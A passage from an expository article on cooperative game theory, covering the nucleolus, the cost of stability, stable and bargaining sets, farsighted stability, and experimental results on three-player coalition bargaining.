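Every stage also fixes the total of at least one more coalition. Suppose that for each remaining coalition, some solution gave it an excess strictly below the minimum ε. The average of these solutions would then put all the remaining excesses below ε, which is impossible. So at least one remaining coalition has an excess of exactly ε in every solution, which fixes its total. Since there are finitely many coalitions, the process eventually fixes every player's payoff and leaves one vector.

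If the core is nonempty, the first programme gives an ε of zero or less. All its solutions satisfy the core conditions, and the later programmes only choose among them. If the core of a superadditive game is empty, the nucleolus still lies in the game's least core, as Maschler, Peleg and Shapley note in *Geometric Properties of the Kernel, Nucleolus, and Related Solution Concepts*.

The nucleolus therefore also helps when the core is too large. Kalai's three municipalities can save 20 million dollars, and the core allows the first to keep any share of this, from none to all. The nucleolus is (10, 5, 5), so the municipalities would pay 10, 25 and 45 million for their shared plant. If we divide each excess by the number of members in the coalition, the result changes to about (13.3, 3.3, 3.3), so here too the result depends on how we measure a shortfall.

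A theorem by Kohlberg from 1971, described in *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set* (Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura, 2019), also lets us check a proposed answer x without solving the programmes. The test starts with the coalitions that have the largest excess at x, then adds those with the second largest, and so on. The vector x is the nucleolus exactly when the collection is balanced at every step. At (45, 40, 35), for example, the first collection is {1, 2} and {3}, and the next step adds {1, 3} and {2}. Each of these pairs is a partition of the players, so both collections are balanced.

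### How large the subsidy can be

The least core and the cost of stability can give very different impressions of how unstable a game is. Strass describes the least core as a fine for leaving and the cost of stability as a subsidy for staying, and compares games such as these two, each with ten players. In one, every coalition earns 1, regardless of size. In the other, a coalition earns 1.8 if it includes player 1 or player 2, and otherwise nothing. A fine of 0.9 per coalition stabilises either game, but the first game needs a subsidy of 9 and the second only 1.8.

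Neither game is superadditive. Bachrach and colleagues prove that in superadditive games the subsidy is at least n/(n − 1) times the fine and at most √n times the fine. With three players, the range is 1.5 to about 1.73 times. For M = 54, the ratio is 6/4 = 1.5.

They also prove that in a superadditive game without negative worths, K is at most √n times v(N). The proof starts from balanced weights that yield K. If two coalitions with positive weight have no common member, their members can spend some of their time in the merged coalition instead without lowering the total worth. We can therefore assume that every two coalitions with positive weight share a member. If one of these coalitions has at most √n members, every other one contains at least one of those members. Each member has only one unit of time, so the weights add up to at most √n. If all of these coalitions have more than √n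 members, each unit of weight uses more than √n of the players' n units of time, so the weights add up to less than √n. No coalition is worth more than v(N), so the bound follows.

Seven players can form seven teams of three so that any two teams share exactly one player and each player belongs to three teams. A coalition earns 1 if it contains a whole team and 0 otherwise. Adding up the conditions for the teams gives 3x(N) ≥ 7, so stable payments must total at least 7/3, which requires a subsidy of 4/3 of what the players earn. This total is fairly close to the bound, which is about 2.65 here. When the players of a superadditive game are interchangeable, the smallest stable total K is always less than twice v(N).

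Some kinds of games have better bounds. Besson Niebles and colleagues study farmers who share a vehicle and must divide the cost of a round trip to their farms and a client. If distances are the same in both directions, a subsidy of half the cost is always enough. Removing one leg from a round trip leaves a tree that connects all the stops, so the cheapest tree costs no more than the trip. Driving along every branch of the tree twice also visits all the stops, so the tree costs at least half as much as the best trip. The game of sharing the cost of a tree always has a nonempty core, so the farmers can cover half the cost of the trip in a stable way. Toriello and Uhan reduce the necessary subsidy to at most a third, which could help a local government budget for it.

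### The work of computing these solutions

Like the linear programme for the core, those for all three solutions contain a condition for every coalition, and they may be hard to solve even when the game has a short description. In a weighted voting game, for example, a coalition wins 1 if its members' weights add up to at least a quota. Bachrach and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given subsidy stabilises such a game is coNP-complete.

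Suppose the weights are whole numbers that add up to 2q, where q is the quota. If the players can split into two groups of weight q, both groups win, so stable payments must total at least 2. If they cannot, every winning coalition has a weight of at least q + 1. Paying each player their weight divided by q + 1 is then stable, and the payments total slightly less than 2. Deciding whether this smaller total is enough therefore means solving the partition problem, which is NP-complete.

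The difficulty comes from large weights. When the weights are small, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the subsidy, and even when they are large, another algorithm approximates it to within any chosen percentage. A simpler rule pays each player their weight divided by the quota, up to a maximum of 1. These payments are always stable, and they add up to at most twice the smallest stable total.

In cost-sharing games, the least core is easy to compute if a new member adds less to the cost of a larger group than to that of a smaller one. If a new member adds more, computing it is NP-hard, and even approximating it is hard, according to *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs* (2023).

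The nucleolus is also NP-hard to compute in general, but convex games are an exception. *Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games* (2025) improves on a polynomial-time algorithm from 2001 that relied on the ellipsoid method, which is usually slow in practice. *Flow Games with Public Arcs* (2026) gives a condition under which the nucleolus can be computed in polynomial time. Its method reduces each later stage to finding the coalition with the largest excess among those whose totals are not yet fixed. *Computing the Nucleon of Matching Games* (2026) uses similar stages to compute the nucleon, which compares coalitions by the proportion x(S)/v(S) instead of the excess. For M = 54, the nucleon is (27, 18, 9).

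### Whether a small excess keeps a coalition together

Iñarra and colleagues treat the negative of a coalition's excess as a measure of its welfare. The nucleolus then resembles John Rawls's principle of helping the worst-off first, applied to coalitions instead of people. This interpretation is questionable because a coalition has no welfare apart from its members', and each player belongs to many coalitions. Coalitions with equal excesses may also differ in how tempted they are to leave. At (28, 18, 8), every pair could gain 4 by leaving, but 4 is 8% of what players 1 and 2 can earn together and 13% of what players 2 and 3 can.

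One reply is that the nucleolus can be justified without comparing excesses. Sobolev proved in 1975 that it is the only solution that always selects a single vector, does not depend on the players' names, adjusts properly to changes of scale, and is consistent. His theorem concerns a version that does not require imputations, but the two versions coincide for superadditive games. Consistency means that if some players leave with their payoffs, applying the solution to the smaller game gives the remaining players the same amounts as before. In the smaller game, the remaining players can still hire those who left for the payoffs they were given.

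Suppose M = 54 and player 3 takes 8, leaving 46 for players 1 and 2 to divide. Player 1 could hire player 3 and keep 40 − 8 = 32, while player 2 could do the same and keep 30 − 8 = 22. Together these claims exceed the 46 by 8, so each player gives up 4, which leaves them with 28 and 18 as before.

Consistency also explains a puzzle about bankruptcy. The Talmud considers three creditors with claims of 100, 200 and 300. It divides an estate of 100 equally, an estate of 300 in proportion to the claims, and an estate of 200 into 50, 75 and 75. Some scholars attributed this last division to a copying error. A separate passage deals with two people who claim a garment. Each concedes whatever they do not claim, and they split the contested part equally. If the first two creditors apply this rule to the 125 they receive from the estate of 200, the first concedes 25 and they split the other 100, which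 gives 50 and 75. In 1985, Aumann and Maschler proved that only one division of an estate agrees with the garment rule for every pair of creditors, and that this division is the nucleolus of a game in which a coalition is worth whatever remains after all the other creditors are paid in full.

These arguments support the nucleolus as a way to divide money, but they don't show that a coalition with a small excess will stay. That depends on the cost of leaving and on which coalitions can organise. All the solutions above treat a group that would never think of leaving the same way as two close neighbours. Besson Niebles and colleagues therefore also study the semicore, which keeps only the core conditions for single players and for groups that leave out one player. These conditions match the complaints of the farmers in their project, some of whom thought they would pay less on their own, while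 others thought a particular member was too expensive to serve. The semicore can also be empty, but the subsidy it requires has a simple formula that uses only the cost for all the farmers and the costs for the groups that leave out one of them.

As in the majority game, a partner in the new coalition may soon receive a better offer from outside it. The bargaining set accounts for such counteroffers.

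## Objections that can be answered: stable sets, bargaining sets and foresight

A division fails the core conditions if some coalition could give all its members more by leaving. But the coalition has a reason to leave only if its members will still be better off after everyone else has responded, and the core conditions don't include those responses. In the majority game, two players could gain by leaving an equal three-way split, but they may prefer to keep it if they expect the third player to lure one of them away afterwards. The core can therefore exclude divisions that no coalition would choose to leave.

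The criticism is weaker when agreements are final. If the two players can sign a contract that neither can leave, their gain is permanent and the equal split really is unstable. When players can keep renegotiating, an offer matters mainly for the later agreements it leads to, and game theorists have developed several concepts for such cases.

### Stable sets

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assess a whole set of imputations at once. As before, y dominates x if all members of some coalition gain in y and the coalition can afford their payoffs. A set Z of imputations is stable if it has two properties:

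- Internal stability: no imputation in Z dominates another one in Z.
- External stability: for every imputation outside Z, some imputation in Z dominates it.

Suppose a coalition objects to an imputation x in a stable set Z by proposing an imputation y that dominates x. By internal stability, y is outside Z, so by external stability some z in Z dominates y. Every objection therefore has an answer in Z. No imputation dominates a core vector, so every stable set contains the core.

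For the majority game, let Z consist of (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½). Moving from one of these to another benefits only one player, who can earn nothing alone, so none of them dominates another. In any imputation outside Z, at least two players get less than ½, because if two players got at least ½ each, they would get exactly ½ each and the imputation would be in Z. Those two players can leave and take ½ each, so an imputation in Z dominates the original one. Z is therefore stable, although the core is empty.

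Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted a stable set as a "standard of behavior". Here, two players share the prize equally and the third gets nothing, but the standard doesn't determine which player that is. None of the three imputations is secure by itself. At (½, ½, 0), player 3 can offer player 2 a share of 0.6 and keep 0.4. But players 1 and 3 would then both gain by taking half each, which restores the standard and leaves player 2 with nothing.

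### Many stable sets, or none

The majority game has infinitely many other stable sets. For each c with 0 ≤ c < ½, one such set contains every imputation that gives player 3 exactly c and divides the remaining 1 − c between players 1 and 2. Within this set, player 1 gains only when player 2 loses, and player 3's payoff never changes, so no two players can both gain by moving from one imputation to another. If an imputation outside the set gives player 3 more than c, players 1 and 2 can leave and share 1 − c. If it gives player 3 less than c, at least one of the other two gets less than 1 − c, and that player can leave with player 3 and take 1 − c while player 3 takes c. With c = ⅓, the set contains the equal split, which the set of three imputations excludes.

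Stable sets can also represent the cartel that the core leaves out in the glove market, where player 1 owns the only left glove and players 2 and 3 own a right glove each. One stable set contains all the imputations (1 − 2a, a, a), for a from 0 to ½. In this set, players 2 and 3 share equally whatever they get from player 1. The set doesn't determine the amount, and other rules for sharing it give other stable sets.

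Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it essential that every game have a stable set, and they had found one in every case they considered. Without side payments, however, a game with only three players can lack one. *The Farsighted Stable Set* (Ray and Vohra 2013), a working paper published in 2015, discusses such a game, in which each player wants a partner. Player 1 prefers player 2, player 2 prefers player 3, and player 3 prefers player 1. Each player gets 3 with the preferred partner, 2 with the other, and nothing if left alone.

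If players 1 and 2 form a pair, player 2 would rather join player 3, who has no partner. If players 2 and 3 form a pair, player 3 would rather join player 1, and if players 3 and 1 do, player 1 would rather join player 2. For any two of these outcomes, one dominates the other, so a stable set can contain at most one. But a stable set must dominate every outcome outside it, and each outcome dominates only one of the other two, so no stable set exists.

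Side payments make such a cycle harder to construct, because players can adjust an offer continuously. William Lucas finally found a ten-player game without a stable set, and published a detailed proof in *The Proof That a Game May Not Have a Solution* (1968). In his game, the five pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7, 8} and {9, 10} each earn 1, all ten players together earn 5, and the five odd-numbered players together earn 4. Twelve other coalitions earn 2 or 3, and the rest earn nothing. The game does have a core, which includes the division that gives 0.9 to each odd-numbered player and 0.1 to each even-numbered one. *Games with No Solutions and Empty Cores* shows that some games with 14 or more players have neither a stable set nor a core.

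No general condition for the existence of a stable set is known. Laplace Mermoud and colleagues say the question may even be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could answer it for every game. More is known about particular markets. Karmokar and Mishra (2026), in *von Neumann-Morgenstern stable sets in job matching problems*, study firms that hire teams of workers and divide the resulting surplus through salaries. The core may be empty when workers complement one another. But if only one assignment of workers to firms maximizes total surplus, which is true for almost all possible values, the outcomes that use this assignment and give nobody a negative payoff form a stable set.

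Two such outcomes cannot dominate one another, because each firm and its team have the same surplus to divide in both. Under any other assignment, the payoffs add up to less than the best assignment would yield. At least one firm and the team it would have under the best assignment therefore receive less than their joint surplus, and they would all gain by working together. If several assignments tie for best, a stable set may not exist. For example, none exists when three firms each need a different pair of the same three workers and each firm would produce a surplus of 1. Even without ties, the set that Karmokar and Mishra identify determines who works where but allows every division of the surplus, so it does little to predict pay.

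### When the core is itself a stable set

If the core satisfies external stability, it is the only stable set. From any imputation outside the core, some coalition then has a reason to move directly into the core. *Attraction of the core and the cohesion flow* (2025) notes that researchers rarely discuss this attraction, though they often call core imputations stable because players who reach one are expected to stay.

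A core can easily lack this property. In the example where the pairs earn 50, 40 and 30, let M = 70 and consider the imputation (10, 35, 25). Players 1 and 2 could earn 5 more together, and so could players 1 and 3. But no core vector gives player 2 more than 30 or player 3 more than 20, so neither of them would gain by moving into the core. We can get a stable set by adding two line segments to the core, one from (20, 30, 20) to (0, 40, 30) and the other from (40, 10, 20) to (45, 0, 25). The imputation (10, 35, 25) lies on the first segment.

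Gillies observed in 1959 that a stable core must contain, for each player, a vector that gives that player only what they can earn alone. In the example, every core vector gives player 1 at least 90 − M, so the core cannot be stable when M is below 90. At M = 90 the game becomes convex, and Shapley proved in 1971 that every convex game has a stable core.

To see why, take an imputation y outside the core, and let S be a coalition with the largest excess per member at y. Divide this excess equally among the members of S, so that S receives its worth. The other players then join one at a time, and each receives the worth they add. Call the resulting payoff vector x, and consider any coalition T. Its members in S receive at least v(S ∩ T), since no coalition had a larger excess per member than S. By convexity, its remaining members receive at least v(S ∪ T) − v(S), which is at least v(T) − v(S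 ∩ T). Together they receive at least v(T), so x is in the core, and it dominates y through S. For example, with M = 90 and y = (20, 20, 50), players 1 and 2 could together earn 10 more. They take 25 each, player 3 adds 40, and the result is the core vector (25, 25, 40).

Games that are not convex can also have stable cores, but for a long time nobody had a test that worked for all games. Grabisch and Sudhölter (2020) provide one in *Characterization of TU games with stable cores by nested balancedness*. One difficulty is that domination isn't transitive. In the majority game, (0, 0.6, 0.4) dominates (½, ½, 0), and (½, 0, ½) dominates (0, 0.6, 0.4), but (½, 0, ½) does not dominate (½, ½, 0).

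Grabisch and Sudhölter therefore use a stricter relation, which they call outvoting. A division x outvotes y through a coalition S if x dominates y through S and also gives every coalition not contained in S at least its worth. Players outside S then have no reason to join a further objection. (It is enough to check a list of coalitions whose conditions determine the core.) Outvoting is transitive. Suppose x outvotes y through S, and y outvotes z through T. Under y, S receives less than its worth, so S must be contained in T. The members of S therefore get more in x than in y, and more in y than in z, so x outvotes z.

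Grabisch and Sudhölter prove that the core is stable exactly when every division outside it is outvoted by some division. For a given division y and coalition S, a linear programme determines whether any division outvotes y through S. Duality turns this into a finite list of inequalities involving balanced collections. The infinitely many divisions y fall into finitely many groups according to which coalitions receive less than their worth, and a second use of duality tests each group as a whole. The second set of inequalities contains the first, so the condition is called nested balancedness. Laplace Mermoud and colleagues turned the test into a computer program.

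One of Grabisch and Sudhölter's examples is equivalent to a glove market in which player 1 owns two left gloves, player 2 owns one, and players 3, 4 and 5 own one right glove each. In the core, every right glove is worth some price p and every left glove 1 − p. Consider (1, 1, 0, ½, ½). Players 1, 3 and 4 can make two pairs but receive only 1.5. A core vector that gives player 1 more has p below ½, so it gives player 4 less. The same applies to players 1, 3 and 5, and no other coalition receives less than its worth. No core vector therefore dominates (1, 1, 0, ½, ½), so the core is not stable, although it meets Gillies's condition, since p can be 0 or 1.

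### The bargaining set

In 1964, Aumann and Maschler proposed a way to assess each division on its own, by asking whether a player who is left out of an objection can defend their share. At a division x, player i objects against player j by naming a coalition S that contains i but not j, and a division y of v(S) that gives every member more than x does. Player j can respond with a coalition T that contains j but not i. It must give its members who also belong to S at least what they would get in y, and its other members at least what they get in x. *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026), which applies cooperative games to statistics, expresses this as a single inequality. Player j has a counter-objection through T exactly when

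v(T) ≥ y(T ∩ S) + x(T∖S).

An objection is justified if the other player has no counter-objection. The bargaining set consists of the imputations at which no player has a justified objection against another.

In the equal split of the majority game, each player gets ⅓. Player 1 can object against player 3 by offering player 2 a partnership in which player 1 gets ⅓ + a and player 2 gets ⅔ − a, where 0 < a < ⅓. Player 3 can offer player 2 the same share and still keep ⅓ + a, which is more than the ⅓ that player 3 needs. By symmetry, every objection has a counter-objection, so the equal split is in the bargaining set.

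At (½, ½, 0), player 3 can object against player 1 by offering player 2 a share of 0.6 and keeping 0.4. To respond, player 1 would have to give player 2 at least 0.6 and keep at least 0.5, but the pair earns only 1, so the objection is justified. Similar objections rule out every other unequal division, so the bargaining set contains only the equal split, which is not in the stable set of three imputations.

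In the three-player example with M = 54, the bargaining set contains only the nucleolus (28, 18, 8), where each pair could gain 4 by leaving. If player 1 objects with player 2, player 2 gains less than 4, because player 1 must gain something too. Player 3 can then match player 2's gain, because players 2 and 3 would also gain 4 by leaving together.

The argument extends to any game with an imputation. Suppose that at the nucleolus, player i's best coalition without j had a larger excess than j's best coalition without i. A small payment from j to i would then reduce the larger excess, which is impossible at the nucleolus unless j receives only what they could earn alone. In that case, j can answer any objection by acting alone. Otherwise, j's coalition has at least as much to distribute as i's, so j can match what i offers to the players they both want. The nucleolus is therefore in the bargaining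 set, which is never empty. The bargaining set also contains the core, since no player has an objection to a core outcome.

However, the bargaining set allows for only one reply to an objection. After player 3's response in the majority game, player 1 has nothing and would probably make another offer. *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games* (2026) describes a stricter version, the consistent bargaining set, in which a counter-objection counts only if there is no valid answer to it. The same test applies to that answer and to every later one.

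### Moves made for the sake of later ones

John Harsanyi made a different criticism of stable sets in *An Equilibrium-Point Interpretation of Stable Sets and a Proposed Alternative Definition* (1974). Suppose that a coalition objects to x by proposing y, and that some z in the stable set dominates y. Under the definition, z answers the objection. But if the coalition prefers z to x, it has a reason to propose y, because doing so leads to z.

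This can happen in the stable set where players 2 and 3, the owners of the two right gloves, receive equal shares. At (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), they could refuse to trade, which would leave everyone with nothing. All three players would then gain by agreeing on (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). This outcome does not dominate the original one in the ordinary sense, because players 2 and 3 cannot earn 0.8 by themselves, but they can reach it by accepting a temporary loss.

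Michael Chwe's *Farsighted Coalitional Stability* (1994) is the standard reference for indirect, or farsighted, domination, the relation Harsanyi had in mind. An outcome y indirectly dominates x if a chain of outcomes leads from x to y and, at each step, some coalition can make the next move and all its members prefer y to the outcome they are leaving. Their payoffs at any outcomes between that one and y do not matter. A stable set defined with this relation instead of ordinary domination is stable against farsighted players.

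The replacement can make either more or fewer outcomes stable. A longer chain gives coalitions more ways to upset an outcome, but a coalition may also hold back from a move that looks good at first. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) applies foresight to voters who can change their own voting rule. A majority may prefer a new rule but keep the old one, because the new rule would lead to a third that they like less than the old one. Foresight therefore allows more rules to maintain themselves.

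### Who decides the outsiders' payoffs

Harsanyi's definition allows a coalition to move from one imputation to another if the coalition's worth covers its members' new payoffs. Because an imputation also specifies everyone else's payoffs, the coalition in effect decides what outsiders get. This is harmless when only one move matters, but Ray and Vohra show how it distorts longer chains of moves.

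In their example, each pair earns 3 and all three players earn 6. Starting from (2, 2, 2), player 3 leaves with 0 and assigns 6 to player 1 and 0 to player 2. Player 2 then leaves with 0 and assigns 6 to player 3 and 0 to player 1. Players 1 and 2, who now have nothing, take 1 each and leave 4 to player 3. Everyone who moves prefers the final outcome (1, 1, 4) to the one they left, so it indirectly dominates (2, 2, 2). No such chain leads back, because the last coalition to move would have to earn enough to cover its members' payoffs, and a pair receives 4 at (2, 2, 2) but earns only 3. Béal, Durieu and Solal proved in 2008 that, apart from trivial games, each of Harsanyi's stable sets consists of a single imputation, which is never in the interior of the core, where every smaller coalition receives strictly more than its worth.

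Ray and Vohra describe an outcome by both the payoffs and the coalitions that currently exist. A deviating coalition can divide its own worth as it likes. Coalitions that lose no members keep their payoffs, at least until the next move. These restrictions almost reverse the earlier result, since every payoff vector in the interior of the core forms a farsighted stable set by itself. In a superadditive game, any payoff vector that forms such a set by itself must belong to the core.

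The proof constructs a path to a given interior vector u from any other outcome. Players who would get more in u leave their coalitions one at a time. If a coalition of two or more players remained at the end, all its members would get at least as much as in u. This is impossible, because u gives every coalition smaller than the grand coalition more than its worth. All players therefore end up alone and then agree to form the grand coalition with the payoffs u.

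With M = 70, this makes (30, 25, 15) reachable from (10, 35, 25), the imputation that no core vector dominates in the ordinary sense. Player 1 leaves first. Players 2 and 3 then have only 30 to share but would get 40 in total at (30, 25, 15), so at least one of them would do better there and leaves too. All three now have nothing and can agree on (30, 25, 15). But a similar path leads from (30, 25, 15) to (25, 27, 18), and another leads back. Each is stable when the players expect every disruption to end there, so foresight supports the core but does not determine which division within it they reach.

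Lucas's ten-player game also has a farsighted stable set, which gives 0.9 to the odd-numbered players and 0.1 to the others. In the majority game, the three imputations in which two players share equally form a farsighted stable set as well as an ordinary one. Ray and Vohra found no game with transferable utility that lacked a farsighted stable set, but left open whether such a game exists. The game of three players looking for a partner has no farsighted stable set.

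A coalition may also be too optimistic about the chain of moves it expects. Dutta and Vohra observe in *Rational expectations and farsighted stability* that indirect domination requires each coalition to gain eventually, but not to choose its best move. Another coalition might also step in and redirect the chain. Ray and Vohra (2019) argue in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set* that many farsighted stable sets remain stable even if coalitions must choose the best available moves. Newton (2020), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited*, found a counterexample to a key step of their proof and added a condition under which the step holds.

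More recent work relaxes the assumption that everyone is equally farsighted. In *Existence of myopic-farsighted stable sets in matching markets*, Dogan and Ehlers (2026) consider markets in which some participants look only at the immediate effect of a move and others anticipate the final outcome. They prove that a stable set exists for any such mixture when each participant has at most one partner. In the set they construct, each farsighted participant's payoff is the same in every outcome, while a myopic participant's payoff may vary. Farsighted stability still involves no discounting or probabilities, as *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) points out, so a player accepts any temporary loss for a later gain, however small the gain or long the wait.

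### The glove market under each concept

The market with one left glove and two right gloves shows how much the assumptions about foresight matter.

| Concept | What players consider before a move | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Core | The immediate gain | (1, 0, 0) |
| Bargaining set | Whether an excluded player can match the offer | (1, 0, 0) |
| Stable set | The immediate gain, but only moves into the set count | A curve from (1, 0, 0) to an outcome where player 1 gets 0 |
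| Farsighted stable set | The final outcome of a chain of moves | All divisions that give player 1 a fixed amount c, with 0 < c < 1 |

The bargaining set agrees with the core because the owners of the right gloves gain nothing by forming a coalition with each other. So if player 1 objects against one of them, that owner cannot form a profitable coalition without player 1.

Farsighted players have other threats. If player 1 gets less than c, they can withdraw until the others agree to c. If player 1 gets more than c, the other two can refuse to trade until both receive more. Once player 1 gets c, only players 2 and 3 disagree, and neither can increase their share by leaving, because the remaining pair can still earn 1. Ray and Vohra prove that, under mild assumptions about what happens to the players left behind, these are the only farsighted stable sets, and that c can take any value between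 0 and 1. None of these sets contains the only core vector.

This conclusion is very sensitive to the numbers. If all three players together earn 1.01 instead of 1, the core has an interior, and Ray and Vohra prove that each vector in that interior forms a farsighted stable set and that no others exist. Player 1 gets more than 0.99 in all of them. An extra 0.01 would thus remove nearly all of the other two players' bargaining power, which is hard to believe of real traders.

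## What people do in experiments

Experiments can show whether one extra glove or an extra 0.01 makes people give up as much as the theory predicts. The experimenter tells participants what each coalition is worth, lets them bargain, and pays them what they agree on. Kalisch, Milnor, Nash and Nering published one of the earliest experiments of this kind in 1954. The experimenter has to check separately whether the grand coalition forms, whether the players earn all the money available, and whether their shares are in the core.

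### Ten games with the same total

In *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining*, Shinoda and Funaki (2025) tested ten games on 360 students at Waseda University in Tokyo. Groups of three had five minutes to bargain. Any player could propose a coalition and a division at any time, and everyone saw every offer. A round ended when all members of a proposed coalition had accepted, and nobody could withdraw afterwards. In every game, players A, B and C each earned 0 alone, and the three together earned 120. 120 groups played each game.

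| Game | Worth of AB, AC, BC | Core | Grand coalitions | Core divisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120, 100, 90 | empty | 19 | – |
| 2 | 120, 100, 70 | empty | 12 | – |
| 3 | 120, 100, 50 | empty | 11 | – |
| 4 | 120, 100, 30 | empty | 14 | – |
| 5 | 100, 90, 70 | empty | 26 | – |
| 6 | 100, 90, 50 | one division | 31 | 1 |
| 7 | 100, 90, 30 | nonempty | 31 | 6 |
| 8 | 90, 70, 50 | nonempty | 63 | 37 |
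| 9 | 90, 70, 30 | nonempty | 51 | 32 |
| 10 | 70, 50, 30 | nonempty | 109 | 109 |

The grand coalition formed in 285 of 600 groups when the game had a core and in 82 of 600 when it did not. But it formed in 26 groups in game 5, which has no core, and in only 31 in game 6, which has one. The worth of AB seems to explain the pattern better than whether the game has a core. In every game except the last, half of AB's worth is more than 40, which is each player's share when all three split 120 equally. A and B could therefore easily see that an even split between them was better than an even split with C.

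Leaving a player out does not always waste money. In game 4, A and B can earn the full 120 by themselves. Only 14 groups included everyone, yet groups earned about 96% of the available total on average. In game 9, 51 groups included everyone, but groups earned only about 80% on average.

Of the 285 groups that formed the grand coalition in games with a core, 185 chose a division in the core. However, 109 of those 185 played game 10, where the core includes the equal split, which 69 groups chose. In games 6 to 9, only 76 of 480 groups ended in the core.

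Many of the other divisions passed a weaker test, the equal division core, which Reinhard Selten proposed in 1972. It counts a deviation only if the coalition splits its worth equally. In game 6, (50, 50, 20) is not in the core because A and C together receive 70 and could earn 90. But an equal split would give A only 45, so the division passes Selten's test. Shinoda and Funaki found that divisions failed this test mostly because players ignored the weakest pair, BC. To avoid being left out, C often gave A so much that C would have done better by splitting evenly with B.

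### Changing the core

In *An Experimental Implementation of the Core*, Leng tested games in which three players could earn 150 points if all of them worked together, but a player alone earned nothing. The experiment involved 630 students and lasted 30 periods. The table shows the six games with a core.

| Worth of AB, AC, BC | Core | Grand coalition, all periods | Average division in the grand coalition, periods 16–30 |
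|---|---|---|---|
| 130, 90, 80 | only (70, 60, 20) | 43% | (67, 61, 22) |
| 130, 110, 60 | only (90, 40, 20) | 25% | (85, 39, 26) |
| 130, 80, 60 | includes (65, 65, 20) | 76% | (70, 68, 12) |
| 130, 100, 40 | gives A at least 80 | 41% | (86, 44, 20) |
| 90, 50, 40 | includes (50, 50, 50) | 90% | (51, 51, 48) |
| 90, 70, 20 | includes (50, 50, 50) | 90% | (51, 50, 48) |

When the core contained a single division, the average shares came close to it, yet most groups left someone out. At (70, 60, 20), A and B have little reason to keep C, because they receive exactly the 130 they could earn as a pair. When A and B formed a pair in the first game, they received about 69 and 61 on average, almost their core payoffs.

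The grand coalition formed far more often in the game with pairs worth 130, 80 and 60, where A and B could receive equal amounts in the core, than in the game with pairs worth 130, 100 and 40, although the two cores have the same size and shape. *Decentralized Matching with Transfers* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found a related effect in two-sided matching markets. Whether the core included an equal split within each pair affected who matched with whom and how much surplus the market produced. Standard cooperative theory predicts no such effect, because the best matching is stable in either case.

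Leng's experiment also lets us compare the core with the Shapley value, which is (60, 55, 35) whether the pairs are worth 130, 90 and 80 or only 90, 50 and 40. But C's average share rose from 22 in the first game to 48 in the second. The core predicts the direction of this change, since it allows C at most 20 in the first game and up to 60 in the second.

In two other games, Leng raised each pair's worth by 10, which made the core empty. The grand coalition formed in 14% of cases instead of 43% in one comparison, and in 7% instead of 25% in the other. Leng reports that players earned 74% and 76% of the available total in these games, but the average payoffs in the same appendix imply 84% and 86%. By the higher figures, groups earned about as much when the core was empty as when it contained one division.

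### Agreements without a core

In *Equal division among the few*, Funaki, Sol and Willinger (2025) studied a repeated game with an empty core and three players in identical positions. More than 86% of the coalitions that formed had two members. Players often proposed coalitions of three in early periods, but others frequently rejected them. Equal splits within a coalition were the most common division and became much more frequent over time.

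Tremewan and Vanberg (2016), in *The dynamics of coalition formation*, tested a game in which three people received a payment at regular intervals as long as a majority agreed how to divide it. Two thirds of the payments gave one player nothing, and almost half of those payments were split equally between the other two. The three possible equal splits between two players form von Neumann and Morgenstern's best-known stable set for the majority game. An empty core doesn't help predict which agreements people will make, but these results show that it doesn't imply random outcomes.

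The evidence conflicts on which solution predicts the payoffs when the core cannot. Rapoport, Kahan and colleagues (1979), in *Coalition Formation by Sophisticated Players*, found that the bargaining set accounted for payoffs more accurately than several rivals, including a theory of Selten's based on equal shares. Most of their games were not superadditive. Shinoda and Funaki found that neither the bargaining set nor the nucleolus explained their results. The findings may differ because of the games or the players' experience.

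The bargaining procedure can matter more than whether a core exists. *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games* (Nash, 2008) proposed a procedure in which players vote for an agent to act for the group. *The Agencies Method for Coalition Formation in Experimental Games*, by Nagel, Nash and colleagues, tried it with people, using the ten games that Shinoda and Funaki later used. The elected agent divided the money, and the others could not refuse. According to Shinoda and Funaki, nearly all groups formed the grand coalition, even though half the games have no core, and more than half of those groups split the money equally.

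Players in that experiment kept the same partners and roles in every round, so they could punish an agent who took too much. Shinoda and Funaki found that keeping the same partners lowered A's payoff and raised B's, but made the grand coalition significantly more likely only if players could also chat. They attribute the difference between the experiments mainly to the procedure. But their participants changed roles and games every round, which would make it harder to build a relationship around one game. Their results therefore don't rule out that repetition with fixed roles mattered.

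### Strong players and extreme markets

Lu and Stancsics (2024) studied free-form bargaining between one strong player, called the monopolist, and two weaker players. Players with more bargaining power earned more, but only when the threat to form a smaller coalition and exclude one of the weaker players was credible. The nucleolus predicts an effect in the same direction, but the payoffs were much more equal than it predicts. Many groups split equally, and participants often appealed to fairness.

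Markets with more traders give stronger support to the core's extreme predictions. *An experiment on a core controversy* (Yan, Friedman and Munro, 2016) tested markets where, as in the glove market, the core gives the entire gain to the side with fewer traders. It compared several sets of trading rules, some of which made collusion easier. Successful collusion was still relatively infrequent and became rarer over time. The side with fewer traders typically received a disproportionate share of the gain, though not necessarily all of it.

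The result weakens the objection that excess traders would form a cartel, at least in markets like these. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* examined a related case in which buyers and sellers continually post offers and the competitive outcome is extremely unequal. Prices still approached the competitive level when traders were told everyone's values and costs, and so could see the inequality. Giving traders market power, the ability to influence prices, prevented this whether or not they had that information.

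### Who can talk to whom

Changing the communication rules doesn't change v, so the core stays the same and any effect must come from something the core omits. Bolton, Chatterjee and McGinn (2003), in *How communication links influence coalition bargaining*, compared several arrangements for three bargainers. In one, each could send messages and offers to either or both of the others. In another, two players could communicate only with the third. Restricting communication strongly affected the outcome, and not always as existing theory predicted. People tended to make offers privately, and the results suggest that players with weaker alternatives would benefit from a more constrained communication structure.

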